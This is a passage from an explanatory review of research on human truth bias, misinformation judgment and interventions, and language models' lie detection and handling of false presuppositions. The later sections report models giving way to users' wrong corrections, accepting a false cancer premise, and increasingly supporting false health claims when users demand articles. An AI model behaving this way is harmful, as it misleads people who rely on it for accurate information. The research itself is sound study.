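Mercier can answer that vigilance depends mainly on the message and its source, and that most experiments leave out the information people need to assess them. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review heard strangers for less than a minute and had nothing to check. Only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to catch lies. People detect lies better when they have more information. In one experiment Street describes, they detected lies about a crime more accurately after learning where it happened and what was stolen.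 In another, knowing the speaker's motive made them almost perfectly accurate. *The Source of the Truth Bias* also fits Mercier's view, since its final experiment linked the bias to whether a statement seemed internally consistent.

Levine and Mercier agree that people should judge what someone says against what they already know. Mercier thinks people do this all the time, while Levine thinks they do it only after something triggers it. The research assistants who pose as participants are a difficulty for Mercier's view, because constantly vigilant people should sometimes catch them. He could reply that the assistants' story is plausible and participants see no motive to deceive, so even a vigilant listener would accept it.

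Liars can deceive even discerning people by choosing a plausible story and hiding their motive. The reviewer of Mercier's book accepts that people are more discerning than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. A manager may reject a stranger's surprising claim and still accept a colleague's invented dentist appointment, because dentist appointments are common and the manager has no reason to ask for proof.

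## Are people too ready to believe false news?

People who judge news headlines in experiments tend to err towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants told true news from false news well, but they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. People who judge strangers' honesty tend to err towards belief instead, so this result is evidence against the idea that truth bias extends to everything people hear or read.

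In a typical experiment, a participant sees about 20 headlines, often with a picture and laid out like a Facebook post. The true ones mostly come from mainstream outlets, and the false ones from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. The participant then rates each headline's accuracy, often on a four-point scale. On average, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, which is a large effect, and true news got the higher ratings in 298 of the 303 results. The leaning towards doubt was much smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations, and appeared in 203 results.

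### How researchers calculate scepticism bias

Scepticism bias means making larger errors on true news than on false news. A perfect reader would rate all true news as accurate and no false news as accurate. The error on each kind of news is the distance between people's actual ratings and these perfect ones, and

scepticism bias = error on true news − error on false news

Pfänder and Altay illustrate the calculation with two imaginary studies, one with doubtful readers and one with trusting readers:

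| | Doubtful readers | Trusting readers |
|---|---|---|
| True news rated accurate | 50% | 80% |
| False news rated accurate | 20% | 50% |
| Discernment (difference between the two) | 30 points | 30 points |
| Error on true news | 50% | 20% |
| Error on false news | 20% | 50% |
| Scepticism bias | +30 points | −30 points |

The two groups differ only in how inclined they are to judge news true. If half the news is true, the doubtful readers judge 35% of all the news true and the trusting readers 65%.

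Rating scales can produce a scepticism bias even when a reader misjudges no headlines. A reader who calls a true story "somewhat accurate" has recognised it as true, but her rating counts as a partial error because it falls short of "very accurate". If she more readily calls false stories "not at all accurate", she will show a scepticism bias. Pfänder and Altay found that the bias came partly from such differences in confidence and partly from real mistakes. The bias was 0.51 in studies with four-point scales, about 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and close to zero in those with seven-point scales. These studies may have differed in other ways too, but the size of the bias is clearly not a fixed feature of human psychology.

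The lean towards doubt is also small in absolute terms. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average rating before weighting by sample size was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. On average, people therefore underrated true news by 0.40 and overrated false news by 0.36. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

### Politics, familiarity and analytical thinking

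People doubt news much more when it doesn't suit their politics. In 14 of the articles, researchers compared headlines that favoured the participant's side with headlines that favoured the other side. The scepticism bias was 0.58 for disagreeable news and −0.20 for agreeable news, while participants told true from false about equally well for both. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, but not gullible about news they like. The second claim is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for agreeable news ran from −0.42 to 0.01, which is compatible with a fair amount of gullibility. The gap of 0.78 between the two bias scores is more reliable than either score alone, because an easier or harder set of headlines could raise or lower both.

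The pattern is similar for politicians' statements. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports that political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily people believed a statement, but only about 0.08 on how well they told true from false.

A person may believe a false headline because she can't tell it from a true one, because she accepts most headlines, or because it favours her side. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats these as separate causes. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. They used signal detection theory to measure how well people told true headlines from false ones separately from how readily they called headlines true.

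They found no overall bias toward judging headlines true or false. Participants were right about 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones. Individual studies varied widely, with some showing a truth bias and others the reverse. Together with the small and changeable bias in Pfänder and Altay's review, these results suggest that people have no strong general bias when they judge headlines.

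People distinguished true news from false far better than they judged strangers' honesty, with an average d′ of 1.19 compared with 0.24. Pfänder and Altay suggest that news offers better clues. The outlets that people trust least publish more false news, and false stories tend to be more sensational and more politically slanted. It is less clear how much it helps to see the outlet's name beside a headline. Sultan and colleagues found better judgments in studies that displayed the name, but Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference.

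Sultan and colleagues also estimated how characteristics of the reader and the headline affected ability and leaning:

| Factor | Effect on ability | Effect on leaning (positive means towards "true") |
|---|---|---|
| Headline seems familiar | no clear effect | +1.03 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | no clear effect | +0.29 |
| Stronger analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
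| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| More formal education | no clear effect | +0.10 |

Familiarity had the largest effect, but only six of the studies measured it, by asking participants whether they had seen the headline before. Believing a headline may make people more inclined to think they have seen it. Familiarity might also explain part of the political effect, since people probably see more news that suits their own side.

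Researchers measured analytical thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who solved more of them judged news more accurately and were more doubtful of it, but they were also more swayed by whether the news fit their politics. One explanation is that they use their skill to defend what they already think. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this political effect because it was small (0.16) and some large studies have failed to find it.

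### Would people doubt the news if nobody asked?

The studies in these reviews asked every participant to judge accuracy. Being asked would end Levine's truth default, so the experiments can't show how people respond to news while that default is still in place. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that the question may have made participants more discerning, and perhaps more sceptical, than they would be while browsing.

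The results are better evidence against a general truth bias, because people in lie-detection experiments also have to judge, and they still lean towards "honest". Street's account could explain why news is different. If people rely on what they know about the setting, low trust in the media should make them more doubtful. The effect of headline format fits this explanation: the scepticism bias was 0.23 in studies that used plain text and 0.56 in those that added a picture and an introductory sentence, as a social media post would. However, these were different studies, and the ones with pictures may have used less believable stories.

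The choice of headlines matters more. Fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that already look doubtful, so their archives are a poor sample of the false news people see. Three American research papers avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as outlets published them. Participants judged the stories shortly afterwards, as did fact-checkers or the researchers. The 10,170 participants showed less discernment than the average for the whole review, and they erred towards belief.

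These participants had to judge accuracy too, so being on guard doesn't by itself make people sceptical. The false stories were probably harder to spot because nobody had selected them for looking suspicious. Participants also saw the stories before a published correction could have reached many people, whereas those in other studies may have recognised old hoaxes that fact-checkers had already exposed. People may therefore lean towards doubt only when they judge the sort of falsehood that ends up on a fact-checking website.

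People are also often more hurried when they read news in everyday life than in the laboratory. If Gilbert were right that people believe first and reject later, hurried readers should call more headlines true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants under time pressure were worse at telling true news from false, though they leaned towards "false" as much as the other participants did. This counts against Gilbert's prediction, but only for people who are trying to judge headlines, not for those scrolling past them to look at a friend's photos.

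### Sharing and repetition

People can pass on a story without deciding whether it is true. They may share it because it is funny or shocking, or because it would matter a lot if true. False news often has these qualities because its writers want attention more than accuracy. Nothing prompts the person sharing it to judge the claim, as with a false assumption built into a question.

Sultan and colleagues' review found that older adults were better than younger adults at recognising false news and more inclined to doubt headlines in general. Yet earlier research found that they share more false news. If people shared only what they believed, older adults should share less of it. Inattention to accuracy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Older adults also visit more low-quality news websites, which gives them more false stories to pass on. In addition, those who take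 part in online experiments may be more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

Inattention could also explain why people who can spot false news sometimes fall for it. Pfänder and Altay argue that, if so, teaching people to spot it would do little good, and that changing their incentives or reminding them to think about accuracy might work better.

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen it before, so a claim that someone scrolls past can still affect them later. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements they are unlikely to know the truth of, then later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements were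 rated about 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature.

The usual explanation is that repetition makes a claim easier to process. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice this ease more readily than its source, and take it as a sign of truth. That is often reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But a false claim can become just as easy to follow if people hear it often enough.

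Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even when participants had the relevant knowledge or could earn money for accurate answers. These results qualify the evidence that background knowledge protects people from falsehoods. A person who knows the facts may still reject a false claim after seeing it repeated, but with less confidence than before.

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) show that the change in perceived truth can be modest. They asked 296 American adults how interesting they found 36 statements. Half were false trivia, such as the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land, and half were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices. Participants then rated the truth of these statements and 36 new ones from 1 ("definitely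 false") to 6 ("definitely true").

| Statements | Average rating when new | Average rating when repeated | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trivia | 2.80 | 2.95 | 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.18 |

An earlier study found a much larger effect for trivia than for conspiracy theories. When Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility, the difference was no longer statistically significant. All four averages are below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so one repetition made people slightly less sure that the statements were false, but on average they still leaned towards rating them false. The experiment can't show what dozens of repetitions over several months would do.

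Ye and colleagues report that the effect also varied with what participants were asked to do when they first saw a statement, and with whether they saw any sign that it was true or false. They recommend encouraging people to assess a claim the first time they see it. Labels can help if they are blunt. In one study, marking a headline as "disputed" made little difference, while marking it as "false" eliminated the effect. People who have seen a false headline several times may also be more willing to share it, which exposes others to it again.

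How much this matters depends on how often people see false news. *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024) cites several studies that found it less widespread than people had feared. Exposure is also uneven. Sultan and colleagues cite research that found that older adults visit more low-quality news websites than younger adults, and that Republicans see and share more articles from unreliable websites than Democrats do. Repetition therefore probably has most of its effect on a minority of readers who return to the same sources, and population averages will understate the effect on them.

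### The cost of telling people to doubt

Because most news is true, extra doubt can do harm by leading people to reject many true stories. Suppose that 95 of the next 100 stories a reader sees are true, and that he judges them as accurately as the participants in Sultan's review did. He will wrongly reject about 30 true stories and believe one or two false ones. Even if believing a false story does more damage than rejecting a true one, a campaign that makes him more suspicious of everything could easily leave him worse informed.

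Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, examined warnings about generative AI. They divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake news, using a made-up story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes as the example. Another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

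The warning didn't help people tell real news from fake, which they did barely better than chance (average d′ of 0.15). But those who saw the warning were more likely to call both real and fake items fake, with an odds ratio of 1.16 compared with the group that saw no video. If people would otherwise call half the items fake, this would raise the share to about 54%. Many viewers said the warning had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

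The analysis behind the odds ratio exaggerates the certainty of the result because it treated more than 7,000 judgments as independent, although each person had made eight of them. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one leaning for each person, the leaning towards "fake" was 0.07 without a video, 0.19 after the art video and 0.22 after the warning. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning increased doubt, although it may well have.

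Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran a larger test with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in six groups saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, advice on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. There were two versions of each kind of post, one of them meant to cause less distrust. Participants then rated three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale. In the United States, their ratings differed from those of a control group as follows:

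| Posts | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks focused on the claim | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | −0.10 (borderline) |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Coverage that added how rare misinformation is | −0.27 | −0.13 |

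Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones. In Poland, none of the posts improved this ability, and ordinary coverage of misinformation reduced it. Four of the six kinds of post also lowered Polish participants' belief in true statements. These included the fact-checks focused on the claim, which had seemed harmless in the United States. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

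Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of true and false news. The fact-checks in the top row reduced belief in false statements about three times as much as belief in true ones. If the same changes applied to everything a person read, and all errors mattered equally, the losses would outweigh the gains if there were more than about 3.3 true claims for every false one.

The harm may be brief, however. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the good and bad effects had disappeared. Most of the posts also left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged, so people became warier of particular statements without losing trust in those who usually make them. Hoes and colleagues later published an *Author Correction* declaring funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, as a competing interest.

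Some training seems to avoid the problem. Psychological inoculation uses games or short videos to teach people common manipulation techniques before they meet them. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this contradicts an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies. The American Psychological Association adds in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that some of the scepticism in other studies may be an artefact of their design, for instance when they show people more false items than true ones.

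That flaw can't explain the results of Tulin or Hoes, since neither used more false items than true ones. The content of the lessons may matter more. Tulin's video warned people about fakes without teaching them how to recognise one, and Levine had already found that suspicion alone leads people to doubt liars and truth-tellers alike. Hoes and colleagues did offer practical tips, but they deliberately chose true and false statements that seemed equally plausible. Learning to notice emotional language or a false dilemma doesn't help a reader judge a false claim that is short, sober and believable, so she has to look up the facts.

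## Do language models take people at their word more than people do?

Some language models label nearly every speaker honest, others lean towards "honest" about as much as people do, and a few lean towards "lying". The same model can switch from leaning towards "honest" to leaning towards "lying" when researchers reword the question or change the type of speaker. Most of the evidence comes from four studies that gave models the usual lie-detection task, which is to read or listen to a statement and then judge whether the speaker is lying.

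Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, compared people with GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and GPT-4, all available in 2023. The people and models made nearly 1,000 judgments in all. People judged 59 to 64% of the statements honest, depending on the prompt, while the models judged 67 to 99% honest. Barkett and colleagues give the details, with the three models averaged:

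| Prompt | Judges | Share judged honest | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | People | 63.9% | 66.5% | 38.7% |
| Neutral question | Models | 99.4% | 99.8% | 1.1% |
| Mentions possible deception | Models | 97.2% | 98.8% | 4.5% |
| States that half are deceptive | People | 59.3% | 59.4% | 40.7% |
| States that half are deceptive | Models | 66.7% | 78.0% | 44.7% |

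With a neutral question, the models caught about one lie in a hundred, and mentioning possible deception barely helped. When the prompt stated that half the statements were deceptive, they caught 45% of the lies but also called 22% of the honest statements lies, up from almost none. Their d′, a measure of how well a judge tells truths from lies, was about 0.5 with the neutral question and 0.6 with the stated odds, though accuracies so close to 0% and 100% make the 0.5 unreliable. Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, mostly because the models stopped calling almost every statement honest.

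Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 expressed no suspicion of deception when it wasn't asked to assess honesty. This resembles Levine's truth default, but it is weak evidence that the model's internal states contained no sign of doubt. Laubrock's probes showed that a model's internal states can contain information that its answer leaves out.

### Do reasoning models doubt more?

Barkett and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are less truth-biased than other models. They gave each of eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts like those in the table above, for 4,800 judgments in total. One of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came out in 2023, and the other seven came out between late 2024 and spring 2025.

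| Model | Reasoning model? | Honest, neutral question | Honest, possible deception mentioned | Honest, odds stated | Average accuracy | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 57% | 1.1 |
| o4-mini | yes | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.5% | 54% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 59% | 0.6 |
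| DeepSeek V3 | no | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 52% | 0.1 |
| o3 | yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 64% | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | no | 53.0% | 51.5% | 21.5% | 52% | 0.1 |

The d′ values are calculated from the accuracies on truths and lies that Barkett and colleagues report. Each share comes from 200 reviews, so its margin of error is up to about seven percentage points.

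Barkett and colleagues report that reasoning models judged 59.3% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71.0% for non-reasoning models. They suggest that the intermediate reasoning steps interrupt the truth default, as slowing down might for a person. But these averages leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were not in the study's matched pairs of models from the same company. Including them reverses the result, to 66.6% for reasoning models and 63.8% for the others.

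Comparisons between matched reasoning and non-reasoning models are also mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were less truth-biased than their non-reasoning partners, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, DeepSeek's R1 judged 78.7% of the reviews honest on average, while its non-reasoning partner, V3, judged 55.3% honest. The gap was more than 32 percentage points when the question was neutral. Whether a model reasons before answering is therefore a poor predictor of its truth bias.

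The paper also concludes that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but their average of 59.3% falls within the 59 to 64% range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. Results are mixed when the prompts are the same. With a neutral question, the three paired reasoning models averaged 72%, compared with 64% for people. When the prompt stated the odds, they averaged 57%, compared with 59% for people. Even these comparisons are rough, because the people judged other kinds of statement besides hotel reviews.

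Barkett and colleagues also see a marked improvement since the earlier study, whose models judged 88% of statements honest on average. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo as a stand-in for the original GPT-3.5, which was no longer available. If newer models were less truth-biased because they were newer, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have had one of the highest rates of the eight models. It had the lowest, judging 42% of statements honest on average. Different texts or a different version of the model could explain this, but either would also make the comparison between the two studies unreliable.

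### Is this sycophancy?

GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 were good at recognizing truths and bad at recognizing lies. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. But the prompts contained no user opinion. The user only asked the model to judge a hotel review that someone else had written.

The difference in accuracy between truths and lies is just Levine's veracity effect, which any truth bias produces in a set with equal numbers of each. With a neutral question, GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of the reviews honest, and it was right about 99% of the truths and 10% of the lies. In a balanced set, the gap between the two accuracies is always twice the distance between the share judged honest and 50%, which here gives 89 points. When the prompt mentioned possible deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse, with 39% accuracy on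 truths and 80% on lies. A test of sycophancy would have to state the user's opinion of a review and check whether the model's judgment moves towards it.

GPT-4.1's strong leaning towards believing reviews also makes its accuracy a poor measure of its ability. Its average accuracy was only 57%, compared with 70% for o3, but both had a d′ of about 1. A judge with that d′ and no leaning would be right about 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 may therefore have separated genuine reviews from fake ones about as well as o3 did, but needed much stronger signs before it answered "lying". This estimate depends on the small number of genuine reviews that GPT-4.1 doubted (one to three in a hundred), and on the bell-curve assumption that Cacioli found unreliable for language models. It is still a good reason not to treat low accuracy as a lack of discernment.

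### One model, two opposite biases

In the studies discussed so far, models judged written statements. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) instead tested gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model from 2024, on recordings. The 12 experiments used more than 19,000 simulated judges, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University news release. Some judges received video with sound, and others received only sound.

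When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them honest and was right 57.7% of the time. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of the interviewees to be lying. In one experiment, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. At those rates, it would judge only about 17% of speakers honest if half were lying and half were telling the truth. In the paper's preprint, the researchers call this a strong "guilt bias" towards people who deny wrongdoing.

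Street's theory of informed guessing describes this pattern well. People seldom have a reason to lie about whether they like a friend, while an interrogation suggests that somebody has done something wrong. If a recording gave the model few clues, it may have relied on these associations. They were a bad guide to the interviews, where the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of honest and dishonest interviewees matched real life. Because the model was so suspicious, it must have recognised fewer than one in six of the honest interviewees.

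Some of the failure was probably a lack of skill. People judge some of these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the recordings contain useful evidence, but the model did worse than chance on them. According to Higley's release, AI in general is much less accurate than people at detecting lies. That goes too far, since all the results come from one model. Markowitz limits his comments in the release to that model.

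### Giving a model a theory of lying

A year later, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether expert knowledge would help. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception. In half of the runs, a search system also added six relevant passages from academic works on the theory. Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, claude-sonnet-4-6 and deepseek-v4-flash) judged 700 statements under each theory, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

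Average accuracy was 54.6%, close to the human average of 54%. It ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory. The share judged honest varied far more, from 32.2% with the verifiability approach to 88.1% with Levine's own truth-default theory. The added passages barely changed accuracy (54.5% with them and 54.6% without) and reduced the share judged honest by less than three points.

The clearest comparison comes from 200 statements about friends, exactly half of them lies. Without the added passages, the results were:

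| Theory in the prompt | Core idea | Accuracy | Share judged honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that others could check | 52.4% | 17.6% |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts contain more details and complications | 51.7% | 40.5% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | Emotions leak through faces and behaviour | 52.9% | 66.1% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars and listeners respond to each other | 51.9% | 69.4% |
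| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control produce signs of lying | 52.2% | 73.0% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars covertly break the norms of conversation | 51.7% | 76.8% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and listeners believe them | 50.6% | 91.1% |

The models were barely better than chance with any of the theories, but how often they judged the speakers truthful varied by more than 70 points. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models "a decision rule" to use when a statement contained little evidence. For example, a judge using the verifiability approach looks for details that someone could check. People rarely give such details when they explain why they like a friend, so a model that applies the rule will judge most of them to be lying.

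On the hotel reviews, the models were about equally able to tell real reviews from fake ones with all seven theories (d′ was roughly 0.9 to 1.3), although their accuracy ranged from 51.6% with truth-default theory to 71.9% with the verifiability approach. Truth-default theory led them to call 98% of the reviews honest, so their ability to tell the reviews apart barely affected their answers.

In one set of interviews about cheating in a trivia game, 94 of the 112 students were honest. Using truth-default theory, the models judged 85% of the honest students and 83% of the dishonest ones to be honest. Using the verifiability approach, they judged 24% and 25% to be honest. The models couldn't tell the two groups apart with either theory, but their accuracy was 74% with the first and 32% with the second, only because most of the students were honest. Levine makes the same argument for truth bias,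 that it makes judgments more accurate where most people are honest.

The full set of 700 statements was uneven too, with 416 (59.4%) honest. Calling every statement honest would have been more accurate than the models were with any theory. The models judged 58.3% of the statements honest, which is close to the true share and so doesn't indicate a bias by itself. But they judged 61% of the truths correctly and 45% of the lies. At those rates, they would call about 58% of a balanced set honest, which is a mild truth bias much like that of people. The overall figures average very suspicious and very trusting runs, though, and a different selection of theories would have changed them.

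The uneven mix also makes the models harder to compare. Claude-sonnet-4-6 was both the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four. Because 59.4% of the statements in the set are honest, a judge who can't tell lies from truth gains nearly two points of accuracy for every ten-point increase in the share of statements they call honest. Claude-sonnet-4-6 may have been better at spotting lies, or its truth bias may have raised its accuracy.

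Even the runs without added passages included a summary of a theory, so the study can't show how these models judge without one. Not every instruction shifts a model's leaning. Markowitz and Levine report that in the 2025 experiments, asking the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or leaning. This may be because a role, unlike most of the theories, gives no guidance on what to look for in a statement.

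### How much evidence does a statement contain?

Models did best on hotel reviews, but those results may overstate how well they detect lies. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, explain that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones were written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The two groups may have written differently for reasons unrelated to honesty. The reviews had also been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume the effect is too small to matter. Both problems could have raised the best result in their study, o3's 74.5% accuracy when the prompt mentioned possible deception.

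Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built a test in which honest and deceptive texts came from the same task. They asked people to argue for a statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even when the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun revolves around the Earth would be deceiving readers by arguing that the Earth revolves around the Sun. Checking the facts alone therefore couldn't show which arguments were deceptive.

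The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, were close to chance on these arguments. With a simple prompt, they called most of the writers honest. The prompt stated that a writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but the models' explanations for their mistakes often cited a correct fact as a sign of honesty.

Asking the smaller models to reason step by step turned their truth bias into a leaning towards "deceptive", which mainly changed which mistakes they made, again with little gain in accuracy. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards "honest" whichever prompt they received. Step-by-step prompting isn't the same as training a reasoning model, but this result also counts against the idea that writing out intermediate steps improves judgment by making a model reflect.

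Information about a particular kind of text can help more than general advice. When Velutharambath and colleagues gave models worked examples similar to the text being judged, the models improved noticeably on two other sets of statements but little on the arguments about beliefs. Examples can show a model the patterns in a set of texts, but they can't supply evidence that the texts lack.

Models can also rely too heavily on a cue that is only partly reliable. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models treated specific details as a sign of honesty and vagueness as a sign of lying. In one group of 67 hotel reviews that lacked detail, the models called every review deceptive, but 13 were genuine. The cue worked fairly well there, but it would always misclassify an honest guest who writes only that the room was clean and the staff were nice.

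Programs trained specifically to detect lies do better than most of the models in these four studies. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 such programs and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced sets. Large language models, mostly prompted without further training, did about one point worse than simpler statistical methods. But much of this research has the same weaknesses as the hotel reviews. Only 12% of the reports used verifiable statements, and accuracy sometimes falls to chance on a new kind of text. The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it includes little evidence on newer language models.

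These results suggest that the share of speakers a model judges honest mostly reflects its default rule for statements that offer little evidence. Training, the wording of the prompt and the apparent setting can all change that rule. A model that calls 90% of speakers honest isn't necessarily worse at telling liars from truth-tellers than one that calls 50% honest. But an insurer that screens claims with the first model will miss far more fraud, and using a more suspicious one will lead it to accuse far more honest customers.

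The newest models in the four studies are claude-sonnet-4-6 and deepseek-v4-flash, which Markowitz and Levine tested in an August 2026 paper. The closest evidence on a later generation comes from a different task. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users dispute seven models' right and wrong answers to factual questions. They measured whether each model gave way more readily when the user was right. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong. Instructing models to change an answer only for checkable reasons mostly changed how readily they gave way, and made only one of the seven better at telling these users apart.

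When a user disputes a capable model's answer to a factual question, the model can work through the problem again and check whether the user is right. It can't check a stranger's account of a friend this way. Better models may therefore improve much faster at resisting wrong corrections than at recognising lies from the words alone.

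## Do language models correct false assumptions in a user's question?

People who ask a chatbot for help often take something for granted in their questions. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user whose 70-year-old mother has just learned that she has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have said that nobody treats the disease at that stage, and the user wants to know what to expect. A language model replied with sympathy and a description of palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the disease. It didn't mention that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma, and sometimes cure it, so the family might not seek treatment.

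The belief that treatment is impossible is a false presupposition, an untrue assumption built into a question. Language models leave many false presuppositions uncorrected. The uncorrected share varies greatly between models and rises when users state the assumption firmly or ask for a piece of writing based on it.

In daily use, whether models correct false assumptions probably matters more than how well they detect lies. About half of the messages people send to ChatGPT seek information or advice, according to a 2025 analysis that *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites. Someone who builds a claim into a question may not doubt it, and a fluent answer that doesn't correct the claim gives her no reason to. People's beliefs also shape how they word their questions. A researcher quoted by the news site Health Tech World points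 out that people who think raw milk is good for them will use search terms that reflect that belief.

A 2026 test of chatbots suggests that open-ended health questions are riskier than closed ones. Reviewers rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, according to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). Most real health questions are open-ended. False presuppositions may explain only part of this gap, because open-ended questions also invite longer answers, which have more room for mistakes.

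Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a reply corrects a false assumption, but their standards differ. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave credit for challenging the assumption "explicitly or implicitly", while Zhu and colleagues gave full credit only if the reply clearly corrected it. This makes scores from different tests hard to compare.

### Five ways of wording a claim

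Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much the wording of a question affects models' answers. They asked models about 1,945 health claims, most of which fact-checkers had already examined, and worded the query for each claim in five ways. For the false claim that COVID doesn't affect vegetarians, the first version neutrally asked whether it was true. In the second, the user leaned towards believing it. In the third, the user mentioned having read a study about it and asked for more information. In the fourth, the user asked for help with a report validating the claim, and in the fifth, the user demanded an article to raise awareness of this "fact".

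ChatGPT supported 26% of the false claims when the question was neutral, 32% when the user mentioned a study, 52% when the user asked for a report and 62% when the user demanded an article. Support rose from 28% with the neutral question to 60% with the demand for GPT-4, and from 32% to 76% for InstructGPT, an older model.

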